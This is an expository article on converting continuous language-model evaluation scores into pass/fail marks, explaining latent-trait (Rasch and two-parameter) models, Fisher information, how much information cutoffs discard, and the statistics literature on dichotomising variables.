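# Turning continuous scores into pass/fail in language model evaluation: what is lost, and how latent-trait models keep it

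## Continuous scores, pass/fail scores and latent-trait models

Evaluators score much of language models' output on a scale. For example, a program may compare a summary with a reference text and return a number between 0 and 1, or a second model may rate the summary 7 out of 10. The statistical models that estimate ability from test results come from school and admissions testing, and the standard ones need each answer marked right or wrong. To use these models with scores on a scale, evaluators often pick a cutoff and count any score at or above it as a pass. With a cutoff of 0.5, a summary that scores 0.48 fails and one that scores 0.52 passes, although a reader might struggle to tell which is better. A summary that scores 0.95 also passes, and the pass/fail results don't distinguish it from the one that scored 0.52.

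A continuous score can take any value in a range, usually 0 to 1, while a pass/fail score, also called binary, can only be 0 or 1. Converting a continuous score to a pass/fail score is called binarisation.

Both kinds of score fit into the same kind of table, with a row for each respondent (a language model taking the test), a column for each item (a question or task), and a score in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, catalogues 84 benchmarks, most of them with such a table. The table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns of zeros and ones. The table for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are done at a computer's command line, has 128 rows and 89 columns of continuous scores. Binarisation is routine enough that the catalogue includes 13 benchmarks with two versions of the same items, one continuous and one pass/fail,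 and several with more than two versions.

### Where continuous scores come from

The main sources are these:

- ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words and short word sequences an output shares with a reference text.
- BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, replaces exact word matches with the similarity between vectors that a language model computes for each word in its context.
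- COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, is a network trained on human judgements of translations, and it predicts quality from the source sentence, the translation and a reference.
- Judge ratings come from a language model that grades the output, say from 1 to 10; evaluators rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1.
- Rubric fractions divide the points an answer earns by the points it could have earned.
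- The correct-option probability is the probability a model assigns to the right choice in a multiple-choice item, after evaluators rescale the options to add up to 1.
- A pass rate is the share of repeated attempts at one item that succeed.

Some of these scores are not strictly continuous. CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, takes ten samples per item, so an item's pass rate can take only eleven values. Rubric scores can involve a good deal of arithmetic. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, each criterion carries between -10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines the score as the total points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points alone, then clipped to the range from 0 to 1. An answer that earns 14 of 20 positive points and loses 8 for a harmful suggestion scores 0.3.

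The same score also means different things on different metrics. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) note that most models score between 0.3 and 0.5 on ROUGE, so a cutoff of 0.5 would fail nearly all of them. They dropped BERTScore on one summarisation dataset because all their models scored within 0.02 of each other.

### Three conversions that are easy to confuse

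An evaluator can turn a continuous score into a pass/fail score by applying a cutoff. On a multiple-choice item, the evaluator can instead grade the option to which the model gives the highest probability, or sample one option according to the model's probabilities and grade that. The table shows one respondent on three items with four options each.

| Correct-option probability | Strongest wrong option | Cutoff at 0.5 | Most probable option, marked | One drawn answer, marked |
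|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 with probability 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 with probability 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 with probability 0.45 |
| Average 0.52 | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.52 expected |

The cutoff and the most-probable-option rule always give the same marks for the same probabilities, but neither is guaranteed to preserve the average score. With more than two options, no cutoff on the correct option's probability can reproduce the most-probable-option rule. Under that rule, a correct option at 0.40 passes if every other option is less probable, while one at 0.45 fails if another option is more probable.

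Drawing an answer, by contrast, gives a mark of 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. The expected mark is still $q$, so the average is unbiased, but each mark adds noise with variance $q(1-q)$. A ROUGE score of 0.52 does not mean that a summary has a 52% chance of being right, which is why binarising text-overlap scores usually means using a cutoff.

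Replacing each item's probability with a pass or fail can change the average score, as Miller (2024) shows with an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose that on a true/false test, the probability of the right answer ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the items. The average probability is 2/3. If the model always gives the more probable answer, its average score is 3/4, because the right answer has a probability above 1/2 on three quarters of the items. Evaluators apply this rule whenever they set the sampling temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always outputs its most probable option. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

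The noise from sampling an answer is the easier fault to reduce. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the mark for a single sampled answer has variance 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from real differences between items and 1/6 from random sampling. Averaging two samples per item removes a third of the total variance and averaging four removes half, but no number of samples can remove more than two thirds, because the 1/12 remains. Using the probability itself as the score removes the full two thirds without repeated sampling. Marking the most probable option also gives a variance of 1/4 in this case, but all of it comes from differences between items, so repeating the question does not reduce it.

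The shift in the average also appears in real records. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) compared 22 models that appear on two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The Open LLM Leaderboard stores a likelihood for every option, while HELM stores whether the model's answer at temperature zero was right. The average probability of the correct option on the Open LLM Leaderboard was systematically lower than HELM's accuracy. When Takayama and Shimizu instead scored each question in the Open LLM Leaderboard's records by whether the most probable option was correct, the average moved much closer to HELM's. The conversion to pass/fail therefore explains a substantial part of the gap, though probably not all of it, since the leaderboards also used different prompts and may have run different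 versions of the models. The remaining difference varied in size between subjects, and sometimes in direction.

The probability a model gives to the correct option is not always available. Some companies do not expose it, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single next-word probability for the correct option. For these models, evaluators have to use marked answers instead, one or several per item.

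### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A latent-trait model, also known as item response theory or IRT, explains the table of scores by quantities that nobody observes directly: a number for each respondent, its ability, and one or more numbers for each item. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a pass as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's ability and $b$ the item's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. A respondent with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 27 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 2.

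Real items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong respondents from weak ones cleanly, and others, such as questions with a wrong answer key, hardly do so at all. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With $a=2$, the respondent from the example now has chances of 88, 50 and 12 per cent on the three items. The curve is steeper around the item's own difficulty. (Takayama and Shimizu also multiply $a$ by a constant, 1.702, so values of $a$ do not carry over directly from one paper to another.)

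The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so analysts fix the scale by convention, often by giving a reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*). The models also assume that scores on different items are independent, given ability. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption.

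### Calibration, then scoring

Calibration means estimating the item properties from respondents that evaluators have already tested. It finds the difficulties, and the discriminations if the model has them, that make the observed table most probable. Balkır and colleagues use a shortcut that calculates an item's difficulty from its average score. With abilities centred on zero, an average of 0.2 gives a difficulty of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and an average of 0.8 gives $-1.39$.

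The number of respondents, here language models, limits how many parameters per item a calibration can estimate well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, had 172 models and 217,268 items, and stayed with the Rasch model because extra parameters per item did not improve predictions. They suspect they had too few respondents to estimate those parameters well.

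The evaluator then scores a new respondent by holding the item properties fixed and finding the ability that best fits the respondent's marks. Suppose three calibrated items have difficulties -1, 0 and 1, and the respondent passes the two easier ones and fails the hardest. In the Rasch model, the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number, here 2. This gives $\theta = 0.80$, where the pass probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00.

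Passing any other two of these items would give the same 0.80, because the estimate in the Rasch model depends only on the number of passes. When items differ in discrimination, the estimate also depends on which items are passed. Suppose three items have difficulty 0, one with discrimination 2 and two with discrimination 1. A respondent that passes two of them gets an estimated ability of 0 if the failed item has discrimination 2, and 0.76 if it has discrimination 1. *Position* (2025), an article on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, warns that such differences are easy to misread, because ability in a latent-trait model is a parameter of that model and need not rank respondents as accuracy does.

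Three marks cannot pin an ability down, of course. Fisher information measures how much a score tells about ability, and for a pass/fail item it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a pass at that ability. It is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where ability equals difficulty, and the item then contributes $a^2/4$. Near $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ it shrinks towards nothing, since a pass that was almost certain changes no one's estimate. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability is about one over the square root of the sum. The three Rasch items above contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, for a standard error of 1.31, which is wider than the spread of a typical reference group. Bringing the standard error down to 0.2 takes a total of 25. With Rasch items that the respondent has an even chance of passing, that means 100 items. With items it passes nine times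 in ten, it means 278.

### Why the models expect right or wrong

Latent-trait models were first developed for educational and psychological testing. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, credits Rasch's work of 1960 and Lord and Novick's of 1968 as the foundation, and test developers later used the method in building and scoring the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Answers on such exams are marked right or wrong, and each person can take a question essentially once, because memory and fatigue would affect a second attempt. The probability that a person answers a question correctly therefore can't be observed directly, and the models are designed to infer it from single marks.

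Pass/fail scores are also mathematically convenient, because the pass probability $p$ fully determines their distribution, which is a Bernoulli distribution with mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. A continuous score with an expected value of 0.7 could be 0.7 every time, a mixture of zeros and ones, or something in between. A model for continuous scores therefore also has to assume a response distribution, which describes how widely the scores vary for a given ability.

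Language models remove the old obstacle because evaluators can put the same item to a model a hundred times in separate sessions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that they can then estimate the pass probability directly. Much of the work on language models still uses methods built for right/wrong answers. Truong and colleagues restricted their study to answers that could be marked right or wrong. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, fitted a right/wrong model and used a cutoff to convert scores between 0 and 1 to right or wrong.

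### What evaluators of language models gain

Latent-trait models allow fair comparison between respondents that took different items. Suppose one language model passes 73 per cent of a set of items with difficulty -1, and a second passes 50 per cent of a set with difficulty 1. The first language model has the higher average, but the Rasch model puts its ability at about 0 and the second's at 1. In practice, language models often take different items. In the table for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, 11 per cent of the cells are empty because older models took only the earlier problems.

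Truong and colleagues compared Rasch estimates with average scores on 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 items from each dataset, using a respondent that they had kept out of the calibration. The range of Rasch estimates included the ability measured on the full dataset, while subset averages were often far from it. In a second experiment, they scored a respondent on 50 items, predicted its answers on 50 others, and measured how well the predictions separated passes from fails, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The Rasch model reached 0.78 and the average score 0.50. But the average score predicts the same probability for every item, so it could not have done better than chance however accurate it was. The Rasch model did better because it uses item difficulty, so the gap is little evidence about which estimate of ability is better. When all respondents take the same items, the Rasch model's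 advantage largely disappears. On a web page that accompanies the paper, Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and average score on one dataset, with identical rankings.

Latent-trait models can also make evaluation cheaper by reducing the number of items needed. A full run of HELM on one model can cost more than 10,000 dollars, according to a figure cited by Maia Polo and colleagues. They found that 100 well-chosen items are enough to estimate accuracy on all 14,000 items of MMLU to within about 2 per cent on average. Hofmann and colleagues pick each next item by its Fisher information. On MMLU, this gave steadier results during training, and a better prediction of how models rank on a related benchmark, than random choice with fifty times as many items. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the same kind of selection needed 53 per cent fewer items on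 average than random choice to reach the same reliability, though simulated respondents presumably fit the model more closely than real ones do. All these savings come from calibrated items and better selection, and were achieved with pass/fail scores, so they are not evidence for or against keeping a continuous score.

Whether a shorter or coarser test preserves a ranking calls for a measure of agreement, and the usual one is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of respondents and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite order and $n$ respondents,

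$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed rankings. If a full benchmark orders four models A, B, C, D and a short test orders them A, C, B, D, the two orders agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is 0.67. Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so reversing two neighbours that differ by a thousandth lowers it as much as reversing two that are far apart. Tau can also take only a few values when the groups are small. Balkır and colleagues rank four models at a time, so each reversed pair lowers tau by a third, and an average tau of 0.75 over such groups means three reversed pairs for every four groups.

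## How much information a cutoff removes

A cutoff discards all differences among scores on the same side of it. Relative efficiency measures how much information remains, as the Fisher information about ability in the pass/fail score divided by that in the original continuous score. At a relative efficiency of 0.5, a test needs twice as many pass/fail items as continuously scored items to reach the same standard error.

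### One cutoff on a normal score

Suppose a respondent's score on an item follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For simplicity, we take $\theta$ to be the respondent's ability and assume $\sigma$ is known. One continuous score then carries information $1/\sigma^2$ about $\theta$ at every ability level.

Now put the cutoff at $c$, which lies $z = (c-\theta)/\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean. The respondent passes with probability $p = 1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. If $\theta$ rises slightly, $p$ rises at the rate $\varphi(z)/\sigma$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. The information in a pass/fail score is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the score, $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $1/\sigma^2$ cancels $\sigma$ and leaves the relative efficiency:

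$$RE(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

With the cutoff exactly at the mean, this is $0.399^2/0.25 = 0.637$, or $2/\pi$. No other position does better.

| Cutoff's distance above the mean, in standard deviations | Items passed | Relative efficiency | Pass/fail items that match 100 continuous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.637 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.581 | 172 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.439 | 228 |
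| 1.5 | 7% | 0.269 | 372 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.131 | 763 |

The formula is symmetric, so the cutoff removes as much information from an easy item that the respondent passes 98 per cent of the time as from a hard one that it fails 98 per cent of the time. Information adds up over items, so a test of mixed difficulty keeps the average of the shares kept by its items. If a third of the items lie at each of the distances 0, 1 and 2, the cutoff keeps 40 per cent of the information.

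The loss grows as the cutoff moves away from the mean score, because the pass rate there barely changes with ability. Suppose two respondents each answer 100 items, and their expected scores are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The average of 100 continuous scores has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the gap between the respondents is one standard error, wherever the cutoff is. With a cutoff halfway between their expected scores, they pass 52 and 48 per cent of the items. Each pass rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap is 0.8 standard errors. With a cutoff two standard deviations higher, they pass 2.56 and 2.02 per cent. The standard error falls to 1.49 points, but the gap falls to 0.54 points, which is only 0.36 standard errors.

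Text-overlap metrics can lose much of their information when a cutoff turns scores into pass/fail. If a respondent averages 0.35 on ROUGE with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cutoff of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above that average and keeps 27 per cent of the information.

A more precise metric can make the pass/fail score from a fixed cutoff less informative. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 above the expected score. It keeps 58 per cent of the information when $\sigma$ is 0.2, 44 per cent at 0.1, 13 per cent at 0.05, and less than a tenth of one per cent at 0.025, where the respondent almost never passes. At that point the pass/fail score carries less information about ability than it did when $\sigma$ was 0.2, although the underlying metric is eight times as precise.

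### More than two grades

Two grades are the extreme case of rounding, and each further grade brings some of the information back. For a normal score, let grade $j$ contain a share $P_j$ of the scores, and let those scores lie on average $m_j$ standard deviations from the overall mean. The grades then keep a share of the information equal to

$$\sum_j P_j\,m_j^2$$

This is the part of the variance that lies between the grades, and the variance within each grade is lost. With a cutoff at the mean, passing scores average 0.798 standard deviations above the mean and failing scores average 0.798 below it, so the share of variance between the grades is $0.798^2$, the same 0.637 as before.

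Cox (1957), in a note on grouping, asked where to put the boundaries so that a given number of groups retains as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. The best boundaries give these results:

| Grades | Best boundaries, in standard deviations from the mean | Information kept | Items that match 100 continuous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
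| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 109 |

Adding just a third grade recovers nearly half of the information the single cutoff lost. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, reached the same 81 per cent for a simpler procedure, which compares the top 27 per cent of cases with the bottom 27 per cent and ignores the rest. Ignoring the middle loses no further information because its average is zero, so a small rise in ability moves as many scores out of the middle grade at the top as it brings in at the bottom.

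Gelman and Park also tried other distributions. When scores were spread evenly over a range, a cut in the middle kept 75 per cent of the information and the best three-way split kept 89. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the figures were 49 and 74 per cent, so even a well-placed cutoff can keep less than 64 per cent. Their setting was a little different, since they cut a predictor in a regression and measured the precision of the slope. In a letter published in Gelman (2015), *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, the psychologist Gary McClelland objected that they had held the residual variance fixed, although cutting the predictor changes it. By his argument, their figures are exact only when the predictor and the outcome are uncorrelated.

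The best boundaries depend on the respondent's ability, which nobody knows in advance, and extra grades help with this too. Five grades with boundaries one standard deviation apart keep 91 per cent of the information about a respondent at the centre of the scale, and 64 per cent for one two standard deviations away. A single cutoff at the centre would keep only 13 per cent for the second respondent. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 therefore loses rather little information, as long as the evaluator doesn't then convert its ratings to pass/fail. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) also notes that four or five groups can make the loss quite small, but that they complicate the analysis.

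Most of the information a cutoff removes is the order of scores on the same side of it. The exact distances between scores matter less. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of how accurate people need AI tools to be, cites the standard results for comparing paired normal measurements. A test that uses only the ranks of the differences has an efficiency of 0.955 relative to one that uses their sizes, and a test that uses only their signs has an efficiency of 0.637.

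### A coin flip with the same mean

An evaluator can also turn a score into a pass or fail by chance, with the score as the probability of a pass. The loss from this conversion doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any score $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the square of the score never exceeds the score itself, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[X^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

The two sides are equal only if $X^2 = X$ every time, meaning the score is always 0 or 1. A coin flip with mean $\mu$ therefore has the largest variance of any score in this range with that mean.

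We can write the variance of a continuous score with mean $\mu$ as $k\mu(1-\mu)$. An average of $n$ continuous scores then has variance $k\mu(1-\mu)/n$, while an average of $n$ flips has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. A flip therefore keeps a fraction $k$ of the information that the average of the scores provides about $\mu$, and it takes $n/k$ flips to match the precision of $n$ scores. If the shape of the score distribution holds more information about $\mu$ that the average ignores, the flip keeps less than $k$ of the total.

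Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a $k$ of 1/3. A pass rate over ten independent attempts at one item has a $k$ of 1/10, because flipping a coin weighted by that pass rate is equivalent to picking one of the ten attempts at random and discarding the other nine.

How the flip compares with a cutoff depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the scores are roughly normal with mean 0.7 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$. Their variance is 0.0225 and the bound is 0.21, so the flip keeps 11 per cent of the information. A cutoff at 0.5 keeps 32 per cent, and a cutoff at 0.7 keeps 64 per cent. But the average of the flips estimates the expected score without further assumptions, whereas to convert a cutoff's pass rate into an expected score, the evaluator has to know $\sigma$ and assume the scores are normal.

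### Dichotomising in psychology and medicine

Psychologists and medical statisticians call binarisation dichotomising, and have argued against it for decades. Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) shows that cutting one of two normal variables in two multiplies their squared correlation (the share of variance that one explains in the other) by exactly $RE(z)$.

Cohen then expressed this loss in numbers of cases. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, the chance of detecting the correlation (the power of the test) is 0.78. A cut at the mean lowers the power to 0.57, the same as using 50 cases without a cut. A cut one standard deviation from the mean lowers it to 0.43, the same as using 35. To reach a power of 0.80, a researcher needs 84 cases without a cut or 133 with a cut at the mean, which is 58 per cent more. The more extreme cut requires about 130 per cent more. These increases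 agree, up to rounding, with the 157 and 228 items above. Cohen acknowledged that real data are never exactly normal and that the correlation after a cut might be 1 to 15 per cent higher than the formula predicts, but still estimated that at least a fifth of the explained variance is lost.

Cutting both variables weakens their correlation more than cutting one, though Cohen got the size of the reduction slightly wrong. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the correct relation for cuts at the means, where a correlation of $r$ becomes $2\arcsin(r)/\pi$. A correlation of 0.40 therefore falls to 0.26. The same problem affects calibration, which estimates an item's discrimination from how scores on that item vary with scores on the others. A correct latent-trait model accounts for the weakening, but it still has less information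 to estimate from.

MacCallum and colleagues also drew a single sample of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, statistically significant at $p = 0.03$. After they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant ($p = 0.15$). Splitting lowers the power of such a study from 0.84 to 0.63, which is equivalent to discarding 18 of the 50 cases. They also reviewed 958 articles in three psychology journals and found that 110 had split at least one continuous measure into categories. Only about a fifth of those 110 gave a reason.

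Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell analysed 21,435 randomised clinical trials, of which 14,211 had a binary outcome and 7,224 a continuous one (van Zwet, 2026, *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*). The trials with binary outcomes had more participants on average, yet larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The trials studied different treatments, and some outcomes, such as death, were binary from the start, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that researchers who use binary outcomes know they need larger samples but underestimate how much larger.

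### Defences and replies

Applying a cutoff to a noisy score leaves the original measurement error in place and adds a new error, because it treats unequal cases as equal. An evaluator who distrusts the second decimal of a ROUGE score therefore has no reason to expect a cutoff to help. Some researchers defend cutoffs as a way to remove noise, arguing that a measure too crude for fine distinctions can still tell high from low. MacCallum and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 cases on a measure with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that true differences make up 80 per cent of the variance in the observed scores. After a median split, reliability was 0.51 when they compared the split scores with the original true scores, 0.50 when they split the true scores as well, and 0.60 when they took each case's long-run pass rate as its true score.

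A yes-or-no decision can be based on continuous measurements. Doctors often say they need binary outcomes because they must either give a patient the drug or not. A commenter on van Zwet's post replied that a track coach who must pick a team doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that reads "fast" and "slow". Similarly, an evaluator who must decide whether a model is good enough to release can estimate its ability from the full scores and apply the cutoff once, to the estimate.

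Senn (2003) argued that a cutoff loses useful information even when people defend it as meaningful in itself, such as the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. Blood pressure matters, he argued, because it predicts strokes, kidney damage and heart disease, and the full reading predicts these better than the diagnosis does. Text-overlap scores are likewise proxies for the quality of a summary or translation, and a round cutoff such as 0.5 doesn't mark a recognised category the way the hypertension cutoff does.

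The critics accept some cuts. MacCallum and colleagues named two rare cases: when a separate statistical analysis has shown two distinct groups with a clear boundary, and when a count has a large pile at one extreme, such as cigarettes per day among people who mostly don't smoke. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, limited cuts to highly skewed variables and nonlinear relations. Vargha and Bergman (2012), in *A Method to Maximize the Information of a Continuous Variable*, argued that with non-normal variables, a well-chosen cut can reveal relationships that the usual analysis misses. Cohen had anticipated this argument. If the relation between two variables is a step, for example, cutting at the step can raise the correlation, but a curve fitted to the full scores would do even better.

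Choosing a cutoff by its results is risky because a median split sometimes strengthens a correlation by luck. When MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a normal population with a correlation of 0.30, the split raised the sample correlation in 2,430 of them. With 300 cases per sample, it did so in 434. Studies of language models often have only a few dozen respondents, so a slightly stronger correlation after binarisation is weak evidence that the cutoff helped. Altman and Royston warned against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the most convincing result, which exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

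### Why processing a score cannot add information

The losses from cutoffs, grades and coin flips all follow from one rule, known as the data-processing inequality. Let $T$ be anything computed from the continuous score $X$ without further knowledge of ability, including a coin flip whose odds depend only on $X$. Then

$$I_X(\theta) = I_T(\theta) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid T)\big], \qquad s = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(X;\theta)$$

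Here $f$ is the probability density of the score, and $s$ measures how strongly a score supports a slightly higher ability over a slightly lower one. The last term of the first equation is the average variance of $s$ among scores with the same $T$. A variance can't be negative, so $T$ never contains more information than $X$. For a normally distributed score, $s = (X-\theta)/\sigma^2$, so the information lost to grading equals the variance within the grades.

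A cutoff loses no information if all the scores that get the same mark give the same evidence about ability. For example, if a judge only ever gives 0.1 or 0.9, a cutoff at 0.5 just relabels the scores. A coin flip that passes each answer with probability equal to its score keeps only 64 per cent of the information in the mean if the two scores are equally common.

The rule describes the information a score contains, but an analysis can extract all of it only with a correct statistical model of how scores depend on ability. With a wrong model, the full scores can give a worse answer than pass/fail marks. Another commenter on van Zwet's post gave an example in which two groups have almost the same mean, 0.001 and 0, but standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a cutoff at -0.5, 31 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second fall below it. Detecting that difference with a power of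 0.80 takes 443 cases per group, while a t test on the full values would need about 39 million because it compares only the means. The full values still contain more information, since comparing the two standard deviations directly would need only about 20 cases per group.

The same case shows that a pass rate mixes a respondent's expected score with its consistency. If two language models have the same expected score, somewhat below the cutoff, the one whose scores vary more will pass more items.

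*Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) reports simulated trials with outcomes graded from nothing bad to the worst result. The standard model for such outcomes assumes that a treatment multiplies the odds of a better result by the same factor wherever the line between grades is drawn. When that assumption held, every binary version of the outcome had less power than the full set of grades. In one scenario that broke it, the treatment reduced the three worst outcomes equally, and all the patients who avoided them moved to the best grade. In that scenario, a single cut between the best grade and the rest had more power than the analysis of all the grades.

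## What a cutoff does to estimated ability

A cutoff changes what the ability estimate measures. A pass rate measures how often a respondent reaches one level, rather than how high their scores are on average. Adding items can make up for the information lost to the cutoff by shrinking the standard error, but it doesn't undo this change in what is measured.

### One point on a curve

A score between 0 and 1 equals the share of possible cutoffs that it passes. A score of 0.58, for example, passes every cutoff up to 0.58 and none above it. The average score therefore equals the pass rate averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1:

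$$E[X] = \int_0^1 P(X \ge c)\,dc$$

On a graph of pass rate against cutoff, the average score is the area under the curve. A single cutoff gives only the curve's height at one point.

Suppose a respondent scores 0.58, 0.52 and 0.47 on three summaries. Its pass rate is 1 for cutoffs up to 0.47, then 2/3 up to 0.52, 1/3 up to 0.58, and 0 beyond that. The area under the curve of pass rate against cutoff is $0.47 + 0.05\times\frac{2}{3} + 0.06\times\frac{1}{3} = 0.523$, which is also the average of the three scores. The pass rate falls from 1 to 0 as the cutoff rises from 0.47 to just above 0.58.

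Curves of pass rate against cutoff can have the same area but very different shapes, because pass rates also depend on how consistent the scores are. A respondent that always scores 0.5 passes every item at a cutoff of 0.4 and none at 0.6. A respondent that scores 0 on half the items and 1 on the rest has the same average but passes half the items at either cutoff, so changing only the cutoff can reverse their ranking.

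Estimates of difficulty and ability depend on the cutoff in the same way. Suppose a large reference group has taken the three items, with scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 on item 1, from 0 to 1 on item 2, and from 0.2 to 0.6 on item 3. With a cutoff of 0.55, 62.5 per cent of the group pass item 1, and the log-odds shortcut gives a difficulty of $\log(0.375/0.625) = -0.51$. The table shows the item difficulties at three cutoffs, and the Rasch ability at each cutoff of the respondent that scored 0.58, 0.52 and 0.47.

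| Cutoff | Difficulty of item 1 | Difficulty of item 2 | Difficulty of item 3 | Items passed | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | -1.95 | -0.20 | 0.51 | 3 | No finite value |
| 0.50 | -1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | -0.51 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 1 | -0.35 |

The respondent's average score of 0.52 is slightly above the group's average of 0.50. Depending on the cutoff, its estimated ability is well above the group's average of 0, somewhat below it, or not finite. With three items, the standard error is about 1.3, so neither finite estimate is precise. Sampling error can't explain the difference between them, though, because every row uses the same outputs.

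Raising the cutoff makes every item harder, but not by the same amount. Between the lowest and highest cutoffs, difficulty rises by 1.44 for items 1 and 3 but by only 0.40 for item 2, because the group's scores on item 2 are more spread out and fewer of them lie between the two cutoffs. If all difficulties rose equally, nothing would change, since the scale has no natural zero.

At the lowest cutoff the respondent passes all three items, and maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of ability. The likelihood is the product of the three pass probabilities, which all keep rising with ability, so it approaches 1 without ever reaching a maximum. If the respondent fails every item, the likelihood keeps rising as ability falls. Analysts often deal with this by adding a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed before any scores are seen. With a normal prior centred on 0, the estimate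 is 0.77 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 1.64 if it is 2. The estimate then depends more on the choice of prior than on the scores. The respondent's continuous scores were far below the top of their range, so the ceiling comes entirely from the cutoff.

The marking rule matters on real benchmarks too: on MMLU, marked answers lead to higher estimated abilities than correct-option probabilities do.

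### Stretches that leave every verdict unchanged

A pass/fail mark doesn't record how far a score is from the cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out what this hides when a language model acts as the judge and its verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. Take a cutoff $c$ and multiply every score's distance from it by the same positive number $d$:

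$$S' = c + d\,(S-c)$$

Cole calls this a stretch. With a cutoff of 0.6 and $d=2$, each score's distance from the cutoff doubles, so scores of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 become 0.00, 0.30 and 0.80. The first two still fail and the third still passes, but the average drops from 0.48 to 0.37.

If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of passing a cutoff $c$ is $\Phi((\mu-c)/\sigma)$. Stretching the scores about the cutoff by a factor $d$ multiplies both $\mu-c$ and $\sigma$ by $d$, so the pass probability does not change. For example, a pass rate of 31 per cent at a cutoff of 0.6 could come from a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.2, or from a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. More items would make the estimated pass rate more precise, but we still could not distinguish these two cases from the pass rate alone.

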